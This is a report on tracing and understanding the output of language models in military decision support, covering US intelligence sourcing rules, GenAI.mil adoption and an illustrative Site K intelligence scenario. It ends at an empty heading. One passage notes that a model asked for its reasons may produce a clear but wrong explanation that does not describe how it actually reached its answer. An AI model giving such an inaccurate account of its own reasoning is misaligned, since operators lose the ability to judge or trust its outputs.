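# Traceability and Understandability of Generative AI Outputs in Military Decision Support

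## Language models in military decision support, and what traceable and understandable mean

In military usage, decision support is software that provides information or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. Older systems plot tracks on a map or calculate fuel and ammunition needs. In the past few years, armed forces and intelligence agencies have added large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to answer questions, summarise reports and draft plans. The operator (the analyst, staff officer or commander who uses the output) has to judge how far to rely on it. Intelligence agencies, defence ministries and alliances have written rules that such output should be traceable to its sources and understandable to the people who act on it. Both terms have more than one meaning, and the way language models work makes both properties hard to achieve.

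### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these parameters so that the model better predicts the next token in an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing. Further training, partly on answers that people have rated, makes the model respond usefully to questions.

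Model memory is what a model learned in training and can state without any retrieved document. Each training document changes a great many parameters by a tiny amount, and each parameter is shaped by a great many documents, so the parameters do not record which document a statement came from. A model may give the range of a radar correctly without any record of whether the figure came from a manufacturer's brochure, a journal or an internet forum. Fluent wording does not show that a statement is true, since the same procedure generates true, outdated and invented statements. Researchers call the inventions hallucinations, meaning output that reads plausibly but is false or has no basis in any source. Because a model generates references in the same way as other text, it can also hallucinate the title, date and serial number of a report that nobody wrote.

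The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to the question and the model answers from them. The answer can then cite these documents, but the model still composes it word by word and can mix in material it learned in training.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually chooses each word partly by chance and because vendors update their models. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot about military uses of language models. On another day, Copilot for no apparent reason added items to its list of documents worth summarising. They consider this inconsistency a major concern for any military application.

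### What armed forces use them for

Johansson and Riihonen, of Tampere University in Finland, examined Copilot's suggestions one by one. Copilot did well on purely language-based tasks, summarising a handbook and a mission report and keeping the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats. Its suggestions for logistics began with route planning and supply-chain optimisation, but narrowed to text analysis, question answering and documentation when they questioned it further. This evidence is thin, since it consists of a model's account of its own uses and a few informal trials on a system built on GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long surpassed. Still, most of the uses that officials have described since are similar to these.

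Summaries for intelligence and operations are the clearest case. During Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US Transportation Command seated data scientists beside the operators who move troops and cargo. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, interviewed the command's chief data and AI officer about the tools they built. According to the summary of that interview in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), one tool selects and condenses State Department cables that bear on access, basing and overflight. Another summarizes the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, work that the official said used to occupy four or five people for hours. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate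 Policy*, an Army captain says an agent drafts spot reports, which are short notices of an event, in 90 seconds instead of about 20 minutes. These figures for time saved come from the people responsible for the tools, and neither account includes an error rate.

A course of action is one candidate plan that a staff weighs against others. Johansson and Riihonen cite research prototypes that generate and analyse such plans, and a wargame study in which language models escalated conflicts unpredictably. Unlike the content of a summary, a proposed plan does not appear in any existing document, which affects what "traceable" can mean.

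In logistics, several systems may hold different figures for the same stock. Defense Logistics Agency officials, whose agency handles roughly 13 billion transactions, told a conference in October that they want a single authoritative source of data instead of "having to go to various systems", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Until they have one, a citation to a real stock record may not show whether that record is the right one.

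Most military use of language models is probably for staff paperwork. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes memos, slides and award packages, and Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, adds reports to Congress. Some of these tools work from a closed collection of documents. Army recruiters have a chatbot that draws only on approved procedures and guidance, and in June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, CDAO (2026), announced the move of a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents to GenAI.mil, the department's general chatbot portal. Answers are easiest to trace to their sources in collections like these, because someone has already decided which documents the tool should use.

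### GenAI.mil and the scale of use

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. In its launch announcement, the War Department (2025) claimed that RAG and grounding in Google Search ensure reliable outputs and dramatically reduce the risk of hallucination, but it gave no figures. Staff learned of the portal from a pop-up on their screens, and several feared that someone had broken into their network. BGR also reports complaints that the cached search results, which are meant to make answers more reliable, could introduce bad data.

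Use still grew quickly. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million unique users after two months. DefenseScoop (2026) reported more than 1.2 million in April, and the CDAO counted over 1.6 million in late June. On 2 July, Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

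Officials gave conflicting figures for use of the portal in September. DefenseScoop's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, as saying on September 22 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million did so nearly every day, compared with roughly 80,000 users of any generative AI when the administration took office. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that a day later Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of up to 2 million people a week, and Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) gives a higher figure. These figures conflict because the number of people who use the portal in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it. Mazol may have had an old figure, since his is close to the one from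 early July, or Stanley may have counted something other than distinct people. By Mazol's lower figures, over half the workforce has tried the portal and about one person in six uses it nearly every day.

On 31 August 2026 the Department of War added two more models, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. According to the department, ChatGPT Mil supports document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an opinion piece, mentions that ChatGPT Mil has an offline search function that supplies detailed citations, but gives no figures on how often these are right. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the wider choice as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". This is optimistic, because models that learned from overlapping text,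 or that receive the same faulty report, can agree on a wrong answer.

Anthropic's Claude was supposed to join them. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons ended that plan. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In late August, a federal judge ruled the department's actions illegal.

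The three models on the portal are cleared only for sensitive but unclassified data. Mazol said the department will extend frontier models to its secret and top secret networks, where most intelligence questions belong. More models are due on the portal, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, an article on the renaming of Stanley's office.

Besides GenAI.mil, the US military uses the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and officials credit it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. An agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command. Officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill,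 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Language models do some of that work, but the published figures do not separate their share from that of the other software.

### The Site K example

To illustrate "traceable" and "understandable", suppose a watch officer asks a language model with RAG whether an air defence battalion is still at Site K. The files contain three relevant reports.

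| Report | Date | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 March | Imagery | Launchers at Site K |
| R2 | 5 March | Partner report, source of uncertain reliability | The unit has left |
| R3 | 6 March | Press article | Repeats R2 |

The model answers that the unit has left, and cites R2 and R3.

This may well be correct. R1 does not contradict R2, since the battalion could have driven away on 4 March. But the officer sees two citations when there is only one source, and does not see R1, the only direct observation in the file.

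### Source traceability and process traceability

Source traceability is the ability to go from a statement in an output to the document or data that supports it. The Site K answer is traceable to its immediate sources, because the officer can open R2 and R3 and find the claim in both. The officer can trace the claim from R3 back to R2 only if the journalist named the origin of the story, because software cannot restore a link that the journalist left out.

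Tracing becomes harder when the output is an inference. Garrett Lee, a vice president at the technology company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example at the conference that MeriTalk covered. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules and its supply-chain, readiness and deployment data, and asks which units are most likely to face readiness problems over the next 60 days. "No single document contained that assessment," Lee said. He was worried about secrecy, because the assessment may be more sensitive than anything that went into it. But the example also shows a problem for tracing, since correct links to all four datasets would show the officer the premises but not how the system reached its conclusion from them. The same is true when the system recommends a course of action.

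Process traceability is the ability to reconstruct which model, version, prompt, data and human edits produced an output. Suppose the relief officer asks the Site K question again the next morning and is told that the battalion is still there, with a citation to R1. Both answers have working citations. Without a record, nobody can tell whether someone removed R2 from the collection overnight, the vendor updated the model, or the second officer phrased the question differently. A file note reading "drafted with GenAI.mil" would not help much, because the portal offers three vendors' models and the department has already ordered its staff to remove a fourth vendor's products elsewhere.

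Conversely, if retrieval fails and the model answers from memory that the battalion has left, the log can still be complete, down to the version number and the second at which the officer pressed the key. An investigator could reconstruct the whole event from the log but would find no document to support the claim.

### Understandability and its neighbours

Understandability is the degree to which an operator can tell what an output claims, what the claim is based on, how certain the claim is and when it may be wrong. The Site K answer states its claim passably, although "the unit has left" could mean all or only part of the unit. It does badly on the other three criteria. It appears to rest on two sources, gives no level of confidence, and omits the doubt about the source behind R2. The answer is therefore traceable to documents but poorly understandable.

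A better answer would be that a single partner source of uncertain reliability reported the unit's departure on 5 March, that a press article repeats this report, and that imagery from 3 March still showed launchers. If a staff officer pastes that sentence into a briefing slide without the report numbers, it remains understandable but loses source traceability, because the commander who reads the slide cannot get from it to R1 or R2.

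People who write about AI often use transparency, interpretability and explainability as synonyms for understandability, and their definitions vary. The differences matter in practice because a vendor can supply any of the three without helping the operator understand the system's output.

Transparency concerns what the developer and the armed force disclose about a system's design, training data, test results and known limits. Even if a vendor published all of this, a watch officer who read it would not learn from it whether R3 depends on R2.

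Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow the internal steps that turn an input into an output. Large language models are hard to interpret because those steps are arithmetic on billions of parameters. A ten-line program that returns whatever the newest report asserts would be fully interpretable, since its programmer could explain every step. But given R1, R2 and R3, it would show the officer only the word "left", without a source or a date.

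Explainability is the capacity to give reasons for a particular output in terms a person can follow, usually after the fact. If the officer asks the model for its reasons, it may generate an explanation that two independent reports, both more recent than the imagery, agree on the departure. This explanation is clear but wrong, because the reports are not independent. It also may not describe what led to the answer, because the model generates explanations in the same way as any other text. An officer who had doubts about R3 might well drop them after reading it.

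An answer can be traceable and understandable in every sense above and still be false, if the source behind R2 lied or saw a different battalion leave. An officer who knows that the claim of a departure depends on that one source can at least ask for new imagery of Site K before anyone plans a flight past it.

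## Sourcing rules of the US intelligence agencies

The most detailed public rules on tracing a statement to its source come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI oversees the US intelligence agencies, including the CIA, the NSA and the intelligence branches of the armed services. Two of the rules, Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs) 203 and 206, date from 2015 and apply to analysts' reports regardless of the tools used. Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, of December 2024, sets out how analysts should cite AI tools. ICD 505, of January 2025, imposes duties on agencies that run AI systems and on staff who work with those systems.

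### What a citation must contain

ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to give readers enough information to judge the quality of the sources and to retrieve them. Analysts do this mainly through source reference citations, which are numbered endnotes. They must add one whenever the text cites a source directly, as in "according to", and whenever a specific part of the analysis, such as a judgment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or level of confidence, depends on a source. If an analyst has high confidence in a conclusion because of one intercepted call, both the conclusion and the level of confidence need an endnote.

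An endnote has nine elements. Five identify the source: its originator, an unambiguous identifier such as a report number, its title, its date and the page, if there is one. Three are classification markings for the endnote, the information taken from the source and the source document as a whole. The ninth is a source descriptor, a short account of what affects the source's credibility, such as its access, motives, possible bias or age. Analysts can leave out an element that would make the endnote's classification higher than the main text's, as long as a reader with the right clearance can still find the source.

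For intelligence and diplomatic reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the source document. If they change it substantially, they must say so and give a reason. Language models make this rule harder to follow because they tend to paraphrase. A summary can change "a source of uncertain reliability" to "a partner source" without any sign to the reader that a warning has been removed.

Each citation should refer to the most original source that presents the information "in a form appropriate for use in analysis". That condition lets an analyst cite a finished translation instead of the raw recording. Because a language model's summary is always less original than the documents it summarises, an analyst should normally cite the documents. ODNI wrote "should" here but "shall" in most of the neighbouring clauses, so the rule is a strong preference rather than a requirement.

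Analysts can also add an appended reference citation for background reading that does not support any specific judgment, but they must explain why they included it. A source summary statement describes the strengths and weaknesses of the whole source base and identifies the most important sources and those that meaningfully corroborate or conflict with each other. ODNI strongly encourages these statements, especially for complex products with many sources, but does not require them.

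When a crisis or a time-sensitive or unit-level military operation leaves no time for full sourcing, an agency can release a product without it, but must reissue the product with full sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. The reissued version helps people who review the decision afterwards, but after 30 days the officer who used the first version will already have acted on it, and a mobile air defence unit may have moved several times.

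Software weakens the case for the delay. ODNI publishes a machine-readable format for source citations, which it designed partly to support ICD 203 and ICD 206. A RAG system that has fetched a report could use this format to fill in the identifier, title, date and markings from the report's data. An analyst would still need time to check that the report supports the statement and that the descriptor is right.

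### Which texts ICD 206 covers

ICD 206 applies only to types of product that the agencies have placed on a central list. A product is something that an agency's analytic component created, that the agency reviewed or validated, and that went to readers outside the agency. A chatbot's reply on a watch officer's screen is not a product, so the citation rules apply to its content only when an analyst puts that content into a listed product.

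This limit matters more as operators put questions directly to software. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that the agencies designed their analytic standards for a world of scarce, secret information in which decision-makers relied on long written reports. Political and military leaders can now buy analysis from a growing number of commercial services, and the piece says the agencies' share of what they read is shrinking, though it gives no figures. It calls for modernising the standards while keeping their core. Its argument fits the text of ICD 206, which treats citations as endnotes to a document and makes no provision for conversations.

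### Separating information from judgment

ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to meet nine standards of "tradecraft", the professional methods of analysts. Most of the detailed demands are worded with "should", but products as a whole must be consistent with the standards, and analysts must receive training in them every year.

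The first tradecraft standard requires products to identify the sources and methodologies behind a judgment and describe their quality, using the descriptors in ICD 206. Because the standard covers methodologies as well as sources, analysts can report that they used a language model without citing it as a source.

The third standard distinguishes underlying information, which is what the sources report, from assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports the argument. A judgment is a conclusion drawn from the information, the analysis and the assumptions. If the argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state it openly and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

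The model's answer to a watch officer that an air defence battalion had left Site K merges information, assumption and judgment. The information is that a partner's source reported the departure on 5 March (report R2). Two assumptions are that the source saw the right battalion and that the battalion did not come back. The judgment is that the battalion is no longer there. The model compressed all this into "the unit has left", which reads like an observed fact. An operator can prompt a model to label each sentence as information, assumption or judgment, which may well help, but someone also has to check the labels.

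Other tradecraft standards concern omissions. Products should acknowledge significant contrary information, assess plausible alternatives and explain uncertainty, for which ICD 203 prescribes a scale of probability terms. They should also explain how a major judgment differs from earlier ones. If the relief officer asks the Site K question the next morning and the model now answers that the battalion is still there, the answer should explain what changed. A chatbot that starts a fresh session for each user has no access to the earlier judgment, so the analyst has to make the comparison.

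### The Site K answer, clause by clause

Suppose an analyst copies the model's answer into a product on ICD 206's central list, along with its citations to the partner report (R2) and the press article that repeats it (R3). The answer does not mention R1, which is also in the file and is imagery of launchers at the site on 3 March.

| Clause of ICD 206 | Requirement | The Site K answer |
|---|---|---|
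| D.3.a(2) | An endnote for every source on which a judgment depends | Complies, since it cites R2 |
| D.3.a(3) | A reader who opens the source can see why it is relevant | Complies, since R2 and R3 both report the departure |
| D.3.a(4) | The most original usable source | R2 complies, R3 does not |
| D.3.a(5) | No source reference citation for merely supplementary information | R3 probably breaches this |
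| D.3.a(6) | Nine elements in each endnote | Fails, since it gives only report numbers |
| D.3.c | A descriptor of factors that affect the source's quality | Fails, since it omits the doubt about the source behind R2 |
| D.3.d | A summary statement on the sources together (encouraged) | Absent |
| D.5 | A preserved record of sources that may change or vanish | Complies if the agency has saved the press article and not just a link to it |

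The verdict on R3 involves some interpretation. An appended reference citation is for information that complements the analysis but does not support any specific part of it. R3 seems to support the judgment, but all its information on the departure came from R2. An analyst could keep R3 as an appended reference and explain that it repeats R2. An analyst who did not know the journalist's source would have no reason to move it there.

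Most of the failures are easy to fix. Software can fill in the missing elements, and R2 already contains the descriptor. A sentence attributing the departure to a single partner source of uncertain reliability would satisfy D.3.c.

The omission of R1 is harder to address because it violates no mandatory clause of ICD 206. Endnotes are for sources on which the analysis depends, and this answer's analysis does not depend on R1. ODNI also tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources, and forbids appended references whose only purpose is to show how widely the analyst searched. These rules are sensible for keeping a report readable, but they assume that a trained person has read the file and decided what to leave out. When a retrieval program made that choice, a reader of the endnotes cannot tell whether anyone considered the imagery.

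A summary statement would probably reveal R1, since its writer has to consider which sources corroborate or conflict. ODNI only encourages this statement, although it is the part of ICD 206 that would help the watch officer most. ICD 203 partly fills the gap by requiring all relevant information. If a developer automated the endnotes and ignored ICD 203, the tool could comply with every mandatory clause on citations and still omit the only direct observation.

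### How ICS 206-01 treats AI tools

ODNI foresaw in 2015 that new kinds of sources would not fit the nine elements, and provided for supplementary standards. One of these, ICS 206-01, covers publicly available information, such as press articles; commercially available information, such as satellite images for sale; and open-source intelligence, which analysts produce from the first two. Federal News Network reports that ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024 to replace a 2017 standard that was not public. The government's database of intelligence releases has included it since March 2025 under the entry *ODNI Releases Intelligence Community Standard for OSINT Discipline* (2025).

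According to MeriTalk, it applies not only to purely open-source products but also to those that combine several kinds of intelligence. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that the new text settles earlier doubts on this point.

The 2017 version of the standard did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research, whose guide for practitioners quotes the standard at length. The new version has citation rules for machine learning, computer vision and generative AI. Citations should give readers enough detail to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. Ervin Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a blogger's checklist and a weaker source, lists what analysts should document: the tool's name, the model's version and relevant parameters, the origin of the training data, and performance figures such as precision and recall.

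These details suit some AI tools better than others. For a computer vision model that marks missile launchers in satellite images, precision is the share of its marks that are launchers, and recall is the share of all launchers that it marks. An analyst can cite both, so the reader knows how often such a mark is wrong. A general chatbot has no equivalent pair of numbers, because its accuracy varies with the question and the documents it receives. Few analysts could describe a commercial language model's training data beyond what its vendor has published.

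*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, by Babel Street, which sells tools to open-source analysts, reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for generative AI. The sample names an invented platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the full prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Chris Rasmussen, ODNI's senior adviser on open-source intelligence, described a more ambitious aim. He said analysts who take answers, inferences or scores from AI should be able to cite them and also "to cite how they were determined", which a platform name and a prompt do not show.

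### Citing the model or the documents behind it

A chatbot's reply can count as a source under ODNI's definition in ICD 206, which includes any piece of information that contributes to the basis of an analysis. Pangea Research compares an AI tool with a human source. The tool's training data corresponds to the human source's access, its accuracy rate to the source's reliability, and its known failures and biases to the source's limitations.

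The comparison is a useful reminder to describe the tool, but the two have different access to events. A human source near Site K may have watched the launchers drive away, while a language model has only what other people wrote or recorded. In a RAG system, the answer should rest mainly on the retrieved reports, so the reader would learn little about its basis from a description of the training data. Even an excellent accuracy rate would not help much, since a model that summarises R2 perfectly will still give a wrong answer if R2 is wrong.

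If the endnote to "the battalion has left Site K" cites R2, the reader can open the report, see its date and the doubt about its source, and ask the partner service for more. The reader can do none of this if the endnote cites ChatGPT Mil and the prompt instead. Where a model has found or summarised documents, the analyst should therefore read and cite the documents themselves, as the preference for the most original source already implies. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Citation Guide* similarly advises students to verify AI output against credible sources and cite those, because AI output, like a private conversation, is often unavailable to the reader.

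Under ICS 206-01, when a data provider is not the original source, as with a reseller, the citation should include who owns or created the data, where it is hosted and what changes the provider made to it. Pangea Research applies this rule to commercial platforms and warns that citing only an AI platform's name gives no information about the databases underneath. A chatbot with RAG resembles a reseller because it passes on other people's reports in altered form.

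Citing only the documents, R2 and R3, is also a problem, because a reader who is not told about the model will assume that a person searched the file and chose them. The better practice is to cite the documents as sources and report the model as part of the method, as ICD 203 allows.

Some citations have to include the model. If a system computes a forecast of unit readiness from four datasets, the forecast appears in none of them, so the reader needs the datasets and a description of the system. When a vision model detects a launcher, the reader needs the image, the model and its error rates. An analyst who studies a foreign government's chatbot for its replies to users about a war should cite the chatbot, because those replies are the evidence.

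The prompt is worth recording because it helps a reader judge the answer. "Explain why the battalion left Site K" assumes that the battalion left, so a reader who sees that wording has good reason to distrust the answer. A reader can also learn from the prompt that the analyst asked only about the past week, or asked for a single conclusion.

It does not let the reader verify the claim. The reader may not have access to the platform, and rerunning the prompt may produce a different answer. Even if the rerun produces the same words, the reader learns only that the model tends to give this answer, not anything new about the battalion.

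A saved copy of the reply is better than a prompt because it at least shows what the model wrote. ODNI already requires analysts to preserve a record of sources that are dynamic or that no agency system stores, and gives the transcript of a chat session as an example. The 2015 wording was presumably meant for chats between people, but it also fits chats with a model. In the Beijing example, the transcript would contain the National Geographic citations the model supplied. Models can invent citations, so an analyst would have to look up each article. The analyst can then cite the articles themselves in the endnotes and include the prompt as a note on how they were found.

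### ICD 505's duties for AI systems and their users

The rules so far concern what analysts write. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505, 2025) extends to AI systems. One sentence deals directly with traceability, requiring agencies to maintain data traceability across AI inputs and AI-derived outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

This requirement is weaker than it may look, because ICD 505 does not define data traceability, set a test for it or name anyone to decide what is practicable. The sentence also follows one about carrying forward the handling requirements of data, such as limits on who may see it. On a narrow reading, an agency could comply by recording which files went into a system and applying their restrictions to the output. The officer at Site K would then know that the answer drew on a file containing R1, R2 and R3, but not which report supports which statement.

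The next paragraph of ICD 505 supports a stricter reading. It requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that staff can follow analytic standards, and it gives ICD 203 and ICD 206 as its two examples. An analyst cannot write a proper endnote if the tool does not show which document a statement came from. A chatbot that answers intelligence questions from model memory alone, with no way to trace an answer to a document, would seem to fail this requirement even though its replies are not covered products.

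Classification rules give agencies a reason to trace AI outputs. If an AI system could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output takes the highest classification of that data, unless staff can justify another marking under existing guidance. If a model has access to secret files, its summary of a newspaper article could therefore be classified as secret. An analyst who can trace every statement in the summary to the article has a basis for marking it lower.

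ICD 505 also requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance through a watermark, when data was produced or "substantially influenced" by AI, unless operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. The directive does not explain what counts as substantial, and the notice need not identify the model or the passages concerned. The notice may also lose its usefulness over time, because once analysts use AI for most products, nearly every product will carry it.

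Intelligence agency staff must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace AI-derived findings "when appropriate", and they remain accountable for the resulting analysis. They must also understand the appropriate use of each AI system they work with. The watch officer, if employed by an intelligence agency, may therefore reject the Site K answer, but the answer has two working citations and no caveat, so the officer would find no reason in it to do so. A commander outside the agencies who receives the finished product has only the notice.

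ICD 505 has three exemptions. It mostly does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on public terms, and it does not apply to trials of a product before purchase. For agencies inside a larger department, it also does not apply to AI that the department provides, as long as the AI is not for intelligence purposes and does not run on the intelligence agencies' networks. The directive therefore does not cover a military intelligence analyst who uses GenAI.mil to draft an award citation, but it appears to apply if the analyst asks GenAI.mil about Site K. ICD 206 has no such exemptions for tools, so its rules still apply to any covered product made with an exempt tool.

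### Whether the rules still stand

All four documents appear to have been in force in late July 2026. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still included them, but this is weak evidence because the page is on an archived website that ODNI no longer updates. The page also carries a notice that the policies are under review for compliance with executive direction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, an independent list, marks two other directives as withdrawn in January 2025 but none of these four. Technical amendments to ICD 505 after the change of administration reflect President Trump's orders against diversity programmes, but the directive kept its provisions on traceability, notice and challenge.

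A larger change came on 5 June 2026, when Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), the memorandum orders the agencies to adopt AI faster and has assurance and accountability among its four pillars. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* adds that it revokes some Biden-era restrictions.

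ODNI based much of ICD 505 on a Biden memorandum of October 2024, including the framework for managing risk, the restrictions on use and the impact assessments. Those parts are the most vulnerable if the memorandum is revoked. The provisions on traceability, notice and the right to reject outputs do not refer to the memorandum and could remain in force without it. ICD 203 and ICD 206 are older and do not depend on any AI policy.

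New rules are likely. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was drafting a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI. A statute limits how far ODNI can go because it requires the Director of National Intelligence to keep up-to-date AI policies on matters including documentation and audits, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. The statute does not fix the wording of those policies, so a successor to ICD 505 could make the traceability clause stricter or looser.

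Practice is also unsettled. More than a year after ICS 206-01 was issued, The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reported that Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years. He said that analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what it produces.

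## Requirements set by armed forces and alliances

ODNI's rules bind intelligence analysts and their agencies, but not a brigade commander who asks a chatbot about Site K or a supply officer who asks it about spare parts. The main texts for these users are the AI principles that the US Defense Department, NATO and the UK Ministry of Defence adopted between 2020 and 2022, and the later policies that added detail. The principles apply to all military AI, from office software to weapons, and are far less specific than the rules on endnotes. All three sets of principles require some degree of understanding, but they differ on who must have it and on whether it must cover the particular answer on the screen or only the system in general.

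### The American principle of traceability

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, proposed in its *AI Principles* that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "traceable", it called for AI engineering "sufficiently advanced such that technical experts possess an appropriate understanding" of the Department of Defense's systems. The department changed the wording when it adopted the principles in February 2020, undertaking to develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" (Department of Defense, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*).

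Both versions list the same things to understand: the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates, with transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

The change from "technical experts" to "relevant personnel" widens the group of people who must understand the technology. Under the draft, the department could have complied by employing engineers who understood its chatbot, even if no watch officer did. A watch officer who acts on the chatbot's answers now has a good claim to count as "relevant". But the principle does not define "relevant", so a programme office could still decide that its engineers are enough.

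The draft also set a goal for a whole profession, so no single system could be judged against it. The adopted text applies to the department's AI capabilities and replaces "should" with "will".

In its explanation of the draft, the Board wrote that commanders, operators and legal advisers need an appropriate understanding of the technologies under their authority. It compared a commander's decision to use an AI system with consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. A commander who does not know how a system behaves has not made an informed decision to use it, and cannot properly answer for the result. However, the Board treated this understanding as part of responsibility and addressed traceability only to engineers. Under the 2020 wording, traceability can cover operators too.

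Neither version mentions outputs. The watch officer could know all about ChatGPT Mil and still not know that both citations in the Site K answer go back to one partner report. The Board was mostly thinking of training data when it wrote about data. It recommended datasheets, which record who collected a dataset, how and for what purpose, and model cards, which do the same for a trained model. For a RAG system, it would be sensible to count retrieved documents such as reports R1, R2 and R3 among the "data sources" that have to be transparent, but the wording does not require this.

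Most of the Board's practical advice is about process traceability. For systems in use, it suggested logging who had access and, for some systems, what they used the system for. It also suggested reviews after each deployment, though small devices in the field may not have space to store the data these reviews need. For systems that keep learning from new data, where nobody can trace everything that went in, it proposed automatic probes, in which software regularly gives the system invented cases and keeps the answers as a history of its behaviour.

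Testers could also probe a chatbot by giving it a made-up file in which a press article repeats a single report, then checking whether it counts one source or two. A failure would warn operators about this error before the real Site K question came up.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Responsible AI* (2022), a set of training slides from a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, interprets the principle more broadly. It includes the rationale for decisions and recommendations among the things personnel should receive, which is much closer to what the watch officer needs. The slides are not official policy, and they also warn that more transparency can create more complexity.

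The Board discussed explanations of outputs under "reliable". It wrote that decision support systems can give recommendations that are effective but look unorthodox to people, and that understanding the logic behind them is critical to trust, at least in the near term.

### How the department filled in the principle

In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, reaffirmed the five principles and named "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice. The Department of Defense's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* lists "warfighter trust", governance, risk management and a trained workforce among these tenets. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan with 64 lines of effort, followed in 2022. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, describes the plan in *Actions and Opportunities to Implement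 Responsible Use in DOD* (2026). The CDAO provides guidance and policy, while the armed services and defence agencies do the work and find the people and money for it. One of the first lines of effort they completed was appointing officials to lead the others.

This arrangement spreads the duty widely, so how well a supply officer understands a chatbot depends largely on what that officer's service has paid for. The GAO reports difficulties with collaboration and staffing.

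The department's Directive 3000.09 sets a more concrete rule for weapons. Since 2012 it has required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The 2023 version also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives them transparent feedback on the system's status. This interface requirement is easier to test than the general principle, since a tester can show a trained operator the screen and ask what state the weapon is in. The directive does not apply to a chatbot that answers questions about an air defence battalion, even if a commander uses the answer to plan a strike.

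The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published the Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023 and later supplemented it with guidance on generative AI. The toolkit leads project teams through questions and assessments as they build and field a system. Its use is voluntary, so teams are not required to answer its questions about traceability.

The Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI, of October 2024, came with a framework of restrictions that covered both the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. One restriction, which bears directly on language models, barred agencies from disseminating intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without a warning that made this clear to readers. A chatbot's unchecked summary of R2 would have needed the warning, but the rule did not require the summary's sources to be visible.

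It is unclear whether the framework still fully applies. President Trump's NSPM-11 of June 2026 revokes some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If the ban on unmarked AI analysis was one of them, ICD 505 still requires the intelligence agencies to tell recipients about AI involvement, but the rest of the armed forces no longer have an equivalent requirement.

### The January 2026 strategy

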